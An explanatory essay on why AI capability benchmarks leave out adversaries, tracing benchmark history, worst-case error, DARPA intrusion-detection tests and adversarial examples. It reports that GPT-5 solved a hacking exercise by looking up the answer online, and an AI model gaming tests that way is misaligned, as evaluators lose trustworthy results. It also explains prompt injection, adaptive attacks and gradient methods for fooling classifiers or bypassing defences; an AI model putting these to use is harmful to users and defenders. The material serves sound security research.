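# Why AI capability benchmarks leave out adversaries

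## Capability benchmarks and adversarial conditions

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare what AI systems can do. There are benchmarks for reading handwriting, answering exam questions, repairing software and operating a computer. When a company announces that its new system is better than the last one, it usually cites benchmark scores as evidence.

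Most capability benchmarks are benign evaluations, in which no one chooses the inputs or changes the environment to make the system fail. Many AI systems are then used in places where someone does try to make them fail. For example, a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through, or a thief hides an instruction in a web page for an AI assistant to read. Researchers study such cases by testing under adversarial conditions, where the test includes a person or program trying to make the system fail. The same system can do very well on a benign evaluation and very badly under adversarial conditions. Benchmark developers have reasons for leaving out adversaries, some better than others.

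### The parts of a benchmark

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can support, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) divide a benchmark into four parts: a task, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric that scores the system's answers, and a leaderboard that publicly ranks systems by score. Their example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, where the task is to name the digit in a small grey image. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe the usual version as having 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The metric is accuracy, and the best methods now reach about 99.87%, or some 13 mistakes in the test set.

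Of the four, the split is the most important scientifically. A program that had memorised its training images would score perfectly on them but could still be useless on a new one, so developers train on one portion of the images and take the score from the other. Benchmarks for today's general-purpose language models often consist of test questions alone, since the models arrive already trained, but the questions should still be new to the system.

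This arrangement took shape over about thirty years. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and collected the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers. They stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards as grids of 12 by 12 black or white points. They wanted to compare character recognition methods that only their inventors had tried. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of competitive testing in AI, recounts that Bledsoe and Browning reported 78.4% accuracy for a method they had invented, but Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6% when they repeated it on their own characters. Woody Bledsoe asked for the cards, trained the method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which may have been the first train-test split. The error rate was still about 60%. By the end of the 1960s a group at the Stanford Research Institute had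 reduced it to 31.7%, while people reading the same characters got 15.7% wrong.

Highleyman offered copies of the data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and other laboratories used it as a standard despite these limitations.

In the 1980s, what had been a favour between colleagues became policy. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded much AI work that fell far short of its promises, and funders had grown wary. In 1986 a DARPA programme manager, Charles Wayne, resumed funding for speech recognition on new terms, which later writers call the common task method or common task framework. DARPA would define the task and the measure of success in advance, every laboratory would work on shared data, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards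 and Technology (NIST), would score the results. One early product was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers each reading ten sentences aloud.

Hardt and Recht quote a later judgement that Wayne's scheme was "glamour-and-deceit-proof". The phrase is a good guide to the threat that DARPA had in mind, which was the researcher who promises too much. Unseen test data and an outside examiner are sensible protection against that person. They offer none against a speaker who wants the machine to mishear, and the TIMIT recordings contain no such speaker. (Sociologists and historians have made wider criticisms of benchmark culture, many of which concern the effects of competition.)

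### Average-case and worst-case error

The score on a test set is an estimate of something larger, namely how often the system would go wrong on all the inputs of the same kind. In symbols, this average-case error is

E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here f is the system under test, x is an input such as an image, y is the correct answer for x, and f(x) is the system's answer. The loss measures how bad that answer is; in the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E, for "expected value", is the average over all pairs of input and correct answer, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the population. With the simplest loss, the whole expression is the share of cases the system gets wrong.

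Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for a test score to be a fair estimate of this quantity. The test data must be independent of the system, so nobody can have trained on them. The test items must be separate random draws from one unchanging population. There must also be enough items, though a fairly modest number will do. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test of 10,000 items gives an error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time. If 10,000 different systems, all fixed before anyone sees the results, take the same test, the margin that covers all of them at once grows only to about 2.5 points.

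An attacker breaks the condition about random draws, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random. The matching quantity for that situation is the worst-case error:

E[max over allowed changes d of loss(f(x + d), y)]

The new symbol d is the attacker's change to the input, and x + d is the changed input. "Allowed" refers to the set of changes the attacker may use, which is fixed beforehand. "Max" means that for each input, the attacker picks the change in that set that produces the largest loss. The correct answer y stays the same, so the set should contain only changes that don't alter the right answer. For example, it could include smudging a 3 but not redrawing it as an 8. The E on the outside still averages over inputs drawn from the ordinary population. Because the attacker changes each of those inputs, the result is an average of worst cases.

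The formula in this form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trace its origins to the statistician Abraham Wald. For images, they let the attacker alter every pixel by up to a small fixed amount. An attacker editing an email or web page doesn't literally add d to x, so "allowed changes" there means any edit on a permitted list.

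Leaving the input alone normally counts as an allowed change, so the worst-case error can never be lower than the average-case error, but it can be much higher. Suppose every image in a test set has 1,000 permissible versions, and a classifier misreads exactly one version of each. Someone who tests it on randomly chosen versions will find an error rate of 0.1%, while an attacker who can always find the misread version will get an error rate of 100% from the same classifier.

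A larger random test also does little to reveal rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, so the tester will almost certainly conclude that the system never fails, even though an adversary searching for the failure may find it quickly.

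The same paper explains why worst-case error is so much harder to measure than average error. Testers can often estimate the average from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but finding the maximum requires a search that is usually too large to complete. They therefore report the damage done by the best attack they found, and the true worst case may be higher. This means an adversarial score depends on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the system.

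### One success in many tries

Attackers have a second advantage, which has nothing to do with cleverness. They can try again.

Suppose that an email assistant mishandles a certain kind of message one time in a hundred, at random. A benign test that presents each message once will record a 1% error rate, and 99% looks like a fine score. Now suppose that somebody profits from the mistake and sends 100 such messages. The chance that a single message fails to do its work is 0.99, and the chance that all 100 fail, if the tries are independent of one another, is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. So the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

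1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. With 300 messages it is 95%. If one success is enough to empty an account, the 1% error rate was an answer to a question that the account holder did not have.

Real systems follow this arithmetic only loosely, because real attempts are not independent. The best data come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker succeeds. The Decoder, in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, reported figures from the security firm Gray Swan for what is now an old model: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% after ten and more than 99% after a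 hundred.

Newer results follow the same pattern, at much lower success rates. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety and performance document released with the model, Anthropic published a July 2026 test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have breached about 27 scenarios. It breached 13, which means the successes were concentrated in a minority of the scenarios.

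So the simple formula overstates the danger when a system's weaknesses are concentrated in a few places. It can understate the danger when an attacker learns from each failure, because it assumes that attempts are independent. In either case, the choice of what to count matters a great deal. The same experiment produced both "0.56% of attempts" and "13 of 40 scenarios", and a reader who saw only the first figure would form a very different impression from one who saw only the second.

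### Threat models and kinds of attack

These numbers mean little until the tester specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Security researchers call this description a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues insist that it cover all three. The goal matters because attackers benefit from some errors and not others. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, wants it to classify a malicious program as harmless, not the reverse. The attacker's knowledge can range from a full copy of the system's internal parameters ("white-box" access) to only the answers it gives ("black-box" access). The threat model must also limit what the attacker can change, because an attacker without limits could simply rewrite the system's code, and no defence would survive that. Without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

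Two attack success rates are comparable only if their threat models match. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about attacks as different as a hidden trigger planted during training and a printed patch that confuses a camera. Benchmarks without an attacker have this problem to a lesser degree, which is one reason their results are easier to rank.

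In a threat model, it matters a great deal whether the attacker responds to the system being tested. Testers fix a static attack in advance and apply it unchanged to every system. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular system or defence under test. Static attacks are convenient and look scientific because every system faces the same attack, but they soon become another fixed set of questions that developers can learn to pass.

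Attacks tailored to their target can succeed far more often than ready-made ones. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes attacks on an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) built on a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest ready-made attack in a public test suite succeeded 11% of the time. NIST's staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the suite's tasks for practice and others for the final test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time with adaptive attacks.

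An adaptive test can also be too harsh. Anthropic describes its own threat model as deliberately permissive, because the attacker can practise on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up, and every further attempt raises the chance that somebody notices. An adaptive result is therefore good evidence that a determined person can find a weakness, but much weaker evidence of how often attacks will succeed in daily use, which it probably overestimates.

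### Hard questions, changed data and gaming

Several other things can spoil a benchmark score, and people often mention them in the same breath as attacks.

A test can be extremely hard without being adversarial, just as a mathematics exam can be hard without anyone interfering with the candidate. The standard terminology blurs this distinction. Researchers who worry that models outgrow their tests have proposed dynamic benchmarks, which get new questions as the models improve. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* uses the standard term for gathering those questions, "adversarial data collection". The purpose is to keep the test hard. There is an adversary of sorts while the questions are being written, but once they are in the test set, they don't change in response to the system being tested.

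Distribution shift is a difference between test data and later data that nobody produced in order to cause failure. The digits behind MNIST are a small example. Hardt and Recht note that in the original NIST collection, the training and test digits came from two different populations, with census employees supplying the training set. A program trained on the first set might well do poorly on the second, but nobody had picked the second group of writers for that purpose. In principle, this kind of shift can be addressed by collecting fresh data from the new population and measuring average performance again. That remedy fails against an attacker, who chooses inputs based on the system itself. If the system changes, the attacks change too, so a sample of past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones.

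Benchmarks can also be gamed, meaning that someone raises the score without making the system better. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned in 1973 against "training on the testing data", by which they meant repeatedly refining a program in response to results on the same test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, connects the problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistic stops being a good measure once people compete on it. Models can game tests too. Evaluators at NIST found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking exercise by looking up the solution online, and other AI systems have also broken the rules of tests. A developer who games a test wants the system to score well, whereas an attacker wants it to do badly in use. Keeping a benchmark's questions perfectly secret would therefore prevent gaming by the developer but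 would not show how the system performs under attack.

### Where the adversarial tests are

There is a large literature on testing AI systems against adversaries, and Carlini and colleagues could already cite work going back to 2004. But people usually build these tests, publish them and report their results separately from capability scores.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a standard procedure for finding which attack programs best expose a model's weaknesses. It is an example of an adversarial test that is built and published separately from capability benchmarks. AttackBench has its own online leaderboard, so readers of an ordinary accuracy ranking will not come across it.

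Anthropic publishes more adversarial test results than most developers, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the prompt injection results in a chapter on "agentic safety" and the capability scores in another chapter. The attack results for computer use begin on page 87, and the score on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, is on page 188. A reader who wants to know how well the model operates a computer when someone is interfering has to combine the two. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, whom Willison (2026) quotes, was proud of the prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5 but conceded that they were "a bit buried in the system card". Other developers published less. In a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI had published a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

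It is reasonable to measure capability without an adversary. A capability score describes what a system can do when everyone cooperates, and some users need nothing more. Someone sorting holiday photographs, for example, faces no attacker and needs only the average-case error. Including an attacker would also tie the score to one threat model and make systems harder to compare. But a buyer, regulator or journalist who takes the benign score as evidence about a hostile setting is making a mistake. How serious the mistake is depends on how much performance drops when an adversary is present, which can be measured by taking a system with a good benign score and testing it under attack on the same task.

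## Intrusion detection and the DARPA tests of 1998 and 1999

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic, or the activity logs of the machines on the network, and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. In 1998 and 1999 DARPA paid for two large comparative tests of these systems, and researchers were still using the data ten years later. The data contained hundreds of attacks. But even in these tests of defenses against adversaries, the attackers could not watch a detector at work and try something else when it caught them.

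### A simulated air force base

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built the tests. Its team came from speech recognition and hoped to repeat what the common task method had done for that field. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) why nobody had managed it before. Most earlier testers had tried one system at a time on a few attacks, or had run confidential exercises. Recordings from a working network would have exposed private mail and security details, and attacking such a network could have stopped important services. The team also considered removing all private content from real recordings and inserting attacks, but somebody would have had to examine every email, file transfer and web session, and the inserted attacks might have left artificial traces.

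So the team studied four months of traffic recorded at Hanscom Air Force Base and more than fifty other bases, then recreated similar traffic on a private network, according to slides by Lippmann (1999). Custom software made a few computers look like thousands. Other programs imitated hundreds of users, such as "secretaries" who edited documents and sent mail, and "programmers" who compiled code and read manual pages. Some of the emails were generated to match the frequencies of words and word pairs in about 10,000 real messages.

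The team released more than 300 attacks into this traffic, nearly all of them scripted, against three Unix machines. Some probed the network for weaknesses. Others were denial-of-service attacks, which overload or crash a machine. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider without an account got into a machine, and in a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account took full control of one. Each attack took between a week and a month to prepare. The team based some on transcripts of real Air Force intrusions and invented four of its own. In one of those four, a program on the victim's machine made a daily visit to what looked like a normal web server, through which the attacker could fetch files and issue commands.

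The six participating research groups received seven weeks of recorded traffic with the attacks labeled, tuned their systems on it, and then ran them on two further weeks without labels. They returned a score for each connection, with higher scores for more likely attacks. Lincoln Laboratory varied the score needed to trigger an alarm and plotted the share of attacks detected against the number of false alarms per day, a version of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. False alarms mattered because analysts have to check each one and stop trusting a system that produces hundreds a day.

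The best system detected about 75% of the 120 attacks in the test, with fewer than two false alarms a day. It and the other systems did much better on familiar attacks than on new ones. At ten false alarms a day, the top two systems in each category detected an average of 63% to 93% of the attacks that had appeared in the training data, but less than 25% of new remote-to-local and denial-of-service attacks. The three leading systems missed all four of the invented attacks. Some detectors also missed a familiar attack when the testers ran it more slowly or used smaller files.

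The team reported this failure in the first paragraph of its paper and focused the next round on new attacks. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe that round in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. It had eight participating sites and 58 types of attack, and some of the victims were Windows machines. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two of the three training weeks contained no attacks, so that detectors could learn what normal traffic looked like.

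### KDD Cup 99

Many researchers used the 1998 DARPA recordings in the version from a 1999 contest held by KDD, a conference on data mining. Salvatore Stolfo and Wenke Lee, who had worked on one of the detectors in the DARPA test, supplied the data. The UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning* describes how four gigabytes of compressed training traffic became about five million connection records, one for each exchange between two machines. Each record lists 41 features, such as how long the connection lasted, how many logins failed and how many other connections had gone to the same machine in the previous two seconds. This let anyone who could train a classifier work on intrusion detection without handling network traffic.

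The contest drew 24 entries. *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) gives the winner's results in full, and its overall accuracy works out at 92.7% of test records. The winning program correctly labelled 97.1% of the denial-of-service records but only 8.4% of the 16,189 remote-to-local records, which were break-ins. It labelled 14,527 of these as normal traffic, the mistake that the contest's rules penalised most heavily. Overall accuracy was still high because denial-of-service attacks generate huge numbers of connections and made up 74% of the records. Another entrant used one of the simplest methods, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new record the label of the most similar training record, and only nine entries beat it.

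### Faults in the data

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) was the first long critique of the DARPA tests. He thought they deserved detailed criticism because they were the only large, objective comparison of detectors.

McHugh's main complaint was about the background traffic. Lincoln Laboratory said that it resembled traffic at real bases but published little evidence for this, and none that a detector would raise as many false alarms on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. On real networks, badly written software sends malformed packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and sudden floods that look just like attacks. As far as he could tell, the simulation included none of this. Its traffic was also light. On the four training days that he sampled, it averaged between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while one university building with about 100 workstations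 averaged 500.

Thin traffic distorts a score based on false alarms per day, because a detector that sees ten times as many connections will raise roughly ten times as many false alarms. McHugh traced this way of scoring to word spotting, the search for keywords in recorded speech, where a military customer wanted to know how many alarms an operator could handle. People talk at a fairly steady rate, but network traffic can vary enormously.

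He also borrowed a piece of arithmetic from Stefan Axelsson, another intrusion detection researcher. Let p be the share of items that belong to an intrusion, d the share of intrusions that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent items that set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that one item in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion, the detector flags every such item (d = 1), and f is 0.1%, which was DARPA's target. In a million items, the operator gets 20 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 2% of the alarms are real. A small error in measuring f therefore matters more than a large improvement in d, and the unvalidated traffic put the measurements of f in doubt.

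The mix of attacks was also odd, with 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, although probes are by far the most common attacks in practice. Because nearly all the serious attacks hit a handful of machines, a team could have reduced its false alarms by ignoring the rest of the base, though McHugh did not accuse any team of doing so. He accepted the finding that detectors were very poor at catching new attacks, since it hardly depended on the background traffic, but he thought the laboratory could have reached it with much less effort.

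Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server and found artefacts of the simulation that could give attacks away. One was in "time to live", a counter in every packet that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. The values 126 and 253 appeared only in hostile traffic, while most background packets had 127 or 254, presumably because the attacks had passed through one more router on the test network. A detector could score well by learning to flag 126 but be useless anywhere else. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulation, the detectors they tried caught fewer attacks.

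Lincoln Laboratory had rejected inserting attacks into real recordings partly because it feared such traces, but its alternative produced them anyway. The error favoured the detectors, but an attacker who learned of a clue like this would change the number. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, found that the data was still widely used, and their analysis tool easily showed that it lacked damaged or unusual packets.

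The contest version didn't have the time-to-live problem, because its 41 features don't include that counter, but it had other faults. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Frequent records therefore dominated both the training and the score. One standard method, the support vector machine, scored only 65% on the test set, largely because it mislabelled a single record that occurred very often. Elkan had mentioned in his contest report ten years earlier that only 77,291 of the 311,029 test records were distinct.

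The test was also too easy. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven common methods three times each, on different samples, and ran the 21 resulting classifiers on the full data. All 21 were right on about 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records. Many published papers had drawn their test sets from the training portion, so a score near 98% was almost no evidence that a method was good. The group released a cleaned version, NSL-KDD, without duplicates and with a larger share of the records that classifiers got wrong. NSL-KDD was a harder test, but it used the same 1998 attacks, and the group acknowledged that some of McHugh's objections still applied. They offered it because researchers had so little other public data. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, in its catalogue entry *KDD Cup 1999*, advises using the original "with reservations, if at all".

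### Attacks that could not respond

Lincoln Laboratory could have fixed all of these faults and still not tested how attackers adapt to a detector. A real attacker who is caught can try another way in, but these attacks were recorded before any detector analyzed them, so the packets were the same whether or not the detector caught them. Whoever prepared the 1998 set also knew nothing about the particular systems that would be tested on it.

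The team tried to hide about a quarter of the user-to-root attacks, for example by encrypting the scripts or spreading the work over several sessions. On average, detectors caught these attacks as often as the plain versions. Lippmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the participants' training data, which included examples of stealth. Encryption tricks that appeared only in the test data often evaded detection.

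The 1999 round came closer to simulating a real opponent because its designers included stealthy variants of old attacks, built specifically to evade the previous year's systems. This is an adaptive attack by the definition in the previous section, though a slow one, since the attackers adapted only once in a year. KDD Cup 99 lacks even that adaptation because it comes from the 1998 recordings. A researcher who reported a new detector's score on it in 2009 was testing against attacks that had not changed since 1998.

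Security researchers already knew what a responsive attacker could do. In 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham pointed out that a detector and the machine it protects may interpret the same packets differently. An attacker can, for example, insert an extra packet that the detector accepts and the machine discards, so that the detector reads a harmless message while the machine receives the attack. All four commercial products they tested were vulnerable. The 1999 DARPA round included a limited number of fragmented packets of the kind they had suggested.

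The fall in detection rates from 63–93% to under 25% measures the effect of novelty, not the size of the adversarial gap. Nobody chose the new attacks of 1998 by watching the detectors and keeping whatever got through. An attacker who did so would probably have evaded detection more often than these attacks did, but the DARPA figures can't show by how much. The figures also come from research prototypes on a simulated network. Ptacek and Newsham tested commercial products, but also in a laboratory.

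### From the laboratory to a working network

Anomaly detection systems learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Tavallaee and colleagues observed that, by 2009, papers were reporting detection rates of 98% with 1% false alarms for such systems. Yet few commercial products used them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson set out to explain this discrepancy.

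Sommer and Paxson's answer is mostly about the task. Machine learning works best when new cases resemble the training data. An anomaly detector has to find attacks unlike anything it has seen, which it can do reliably only if its training data covers everything normal. (This is the "closed world" of the title.) Normal traffic is too varied for that, and a new application or a large backup can change it suddenly. Most unusual events are harmless, so an operator who learns only that something is unusual still has to work out whether it matters. They call this the semantic gap. Mistakes also do more harm than in a task like recommending books, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed intrusion can do serious damage.

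They also discussed the adversary, but gave it less weight than one might expect. They argued that most attackers were looking for any vulnerable machine rather than a particular victim, so they had little reason to study one site's detector. For many sites, the other problems did more harm.

This is a good objection to blaming the whole gap between laboratory and operational performance on the missing adversary. A detector that produces more false alarms than its operators can handle fails even without a clever attacker. However, the argument assumes that attackers don't care whom they hit. That may be reasonable for a small business, but it is a poor assumption for an air force base, which is what DARPA had chosen to simulate.

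### Time order and threat models

Later work on malicious software separated some of these problems more carefully. In 2019 Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues published TESSERACT, a framework for testing malware detectors in time order. Published detectors for Android phones had reached F1 scores, which combine missed malware and false alarms, of up to 0.99 out of 1. Many of those tests had mixed apps from different years before splitting them into training and test sets, so a detector could train on malware from after the period on which it was tested. Test sets also often held a far larger share of malware than a phone's owner would encounter. TESSERACT re-examined three detectors on about 129,000 apps spanning three years, training on earlier apps and testing on later ones in realistic proportions. It found that the published scores had been too high.

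These results concern time and sampling. Malware authors rewrite their programs to avoid detection, so some of the change from year to year is the work of adversaries. But the people who wrote those apps were responding, if at all, to whatever phone companies and antivirus firms were using at the time. They had never seen the detectors in the experiment. Testing in time order shows how fast a detector goes out of date, but even one that stays accurate over time might fail quickly against someone who set out to beat it.

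In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in 30 papers from the previous ten years of leading security conferences. They checked for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent what a system would meet in use, affected 90% of the papers at least in part. Data snooping, where a system learns from information it would not have in practice, such as data from the future, affected 73%. In one of their experiments, on recorded traffic from the Mirai botnet (a network of hijacked household devices), a simple count of packets over time detected the attack better than a published system built from many neural networks. As with the nearest-neighbour entry in 1999, the dataset had made a sophisticated method look necessary when it wasn't.

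Arp and colleagues also found that more than half of the papers, which came from top security venues, had an at least partly inappropriate threat model. Some, for example, had not considered an attacker who would target the learning system itself. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an opponent who targets the particular system under test and, where possible, knows how it works, but a recording made in advance cannot include such an opponent.

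## Image recognition, ImageNet and adversarial examples

Image recognition researchers have tested classifiers against opponents of that kind since 2013, when programs were becoming very good at ImageNet. Most of these researchers measured progress with ImageNet, a benchmark that has no opponent.

### What ImageNet scored

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted into about 22,000 categories. The benchmark, an annual contest that began in 2010, used 1,000 of those categories. The organisers took photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check the labels (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then labelled 100,000 others whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. The aim was to help people find and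 caption pictures. The photographers had uploaded their pictures for their own reasons, not to fool a classifier.

Because each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows several things, the organisers let programs make five guesses. The main score, top-5 error, is the share of photographs for which none of the five is right. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning score fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014. By 2017 it was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

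The most famous score came from outside the contest. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% for a combination of six networks built at Microsoft. This was the first published result to beat the human figure of 5.1%.

That human figure was one person's score. Russakovsky and colleagues asked two people to do the task on a web page that listed all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs. The first practised on 500 photographs and then got 5.1% of 1,500 test photographs wrong. The second practised on only 100 and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. Nearly half of those errors were due to overlooking the right category in the list. With 1,500 photographs, the first person's score has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is about seven times the machine's lead.

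Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machines generally see better than people. Their system was better at telling apart similar species and breeds, which most people cannot do, but it still failed on some pictures that people find easy, including 38% of the "spotlight" photographs.

### How adversarial examples work

By then, researchers had known for over a year that such networks could fail on photographs that look perfectly normal. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with a photograph x that a network f labelled correctly. They picked a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r such that

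f(x + r) = l

with every pixel still in the valid range of brightness. Finding the very smallest change is too hard, so they used a standard optimisation program that adjusted r little by little, keeping it small while pushing the network towards the wrong label.

Szegedy and colleagues found small changes that made every network they studied mislabel every image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet labelled one set of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals. The average change was less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

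Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy much less than deliberate changes do, which is the difference between average-case and worst-case error. In one experiment, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after so much random noise was added that people could hardly read them. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Images altered to fool one network could also fool others. A smaller network misclassified 20% of digits altered to fool another network, but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise. An attacker without access to the target can therefore develop altered images on a substitute network, though with less success.

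Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method, which turns the usual training procedure around. In training, a cost J measures how wrong the network's answer is. A calculation called the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each of the network's parameters to lower that cost. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates the gradient for the pixels instead, to find out whether making each one brighter would raise or lower the cost. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises it:

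change = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for the image and y for its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J is a list with one number for each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each number.

A simple classifier shows how such small changes add up. It takes images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and sums the results. It labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. One photograph of a cat has a total of +0.6.

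The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight, in each case by 0.01, which is less than three brightness steps. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1. The photograph now scores −0.4, and the classifier labels it "dog".

If the attacker had chosen each pixel's direction by coin toss, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The total would typically have moved by about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth as much. The advantage of choosing the directions grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. ImageNet networks of that period usually took about 150,000 values per photograph (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), which would make a chosen change nearly 400 times as effective as a random one.

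Real neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like it to have the same weakness. A simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s got 1.6% of the original images wrong and 99% of the altered ones. The attack could change each pixel by a quarter of its range, which is a large change, but people can still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of its altered images wrong. When the team included altered images in the training, the figure fell to 17.9%. This method is called adversarial training, and the best defences are still versions of it. Mądry and colleagues later strengthened both the attack and the training by taking many small steps instead of one large one.

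### New photographs without an attacker

Classifiers also do worse on new photographs that nobody has tampered with. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking pictures uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and giving online workers the original instructions. Accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

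The test was too large for chance to explain the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original scores by using only the easiest pictures they had collected. Years of tuning models on the same test photographs does not seem to explain the drop. If it did, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. They lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

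This is distribution shift, which differs from an attack in both size and kind. It lowered the best model's accuracy by about 11 points, whereas Szegedy and colleagues could make their networks fail on every image. Because the models' ranking barely changed on the new photographs, ImageNet remained a good guide to which model was better, even though it overstated how good the models were.

### Why failed defences looked strong

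Researchers proposed many ways to protect classifiers, but stronger attacks soon defeated most of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The papers argued that the defences held against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine had the same flaw.

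The usual attacks need a gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. A defence can make that gradient useless, for example by rounding the brightness of every pixel before the image reaches the network. A slight change to a pixel then usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Other defences had the same effect by altering each image at random or running it through a very long chain of calculations. Images that fool the network still exist, but the attack fails to find them, so the network looks robust.

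Athalye and colleagues found ways round each version. If a preparatory step such as rounding hardly changes the image, the attacker can run it as normal but ignore it when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack over many iterations. If a defence alters images at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.

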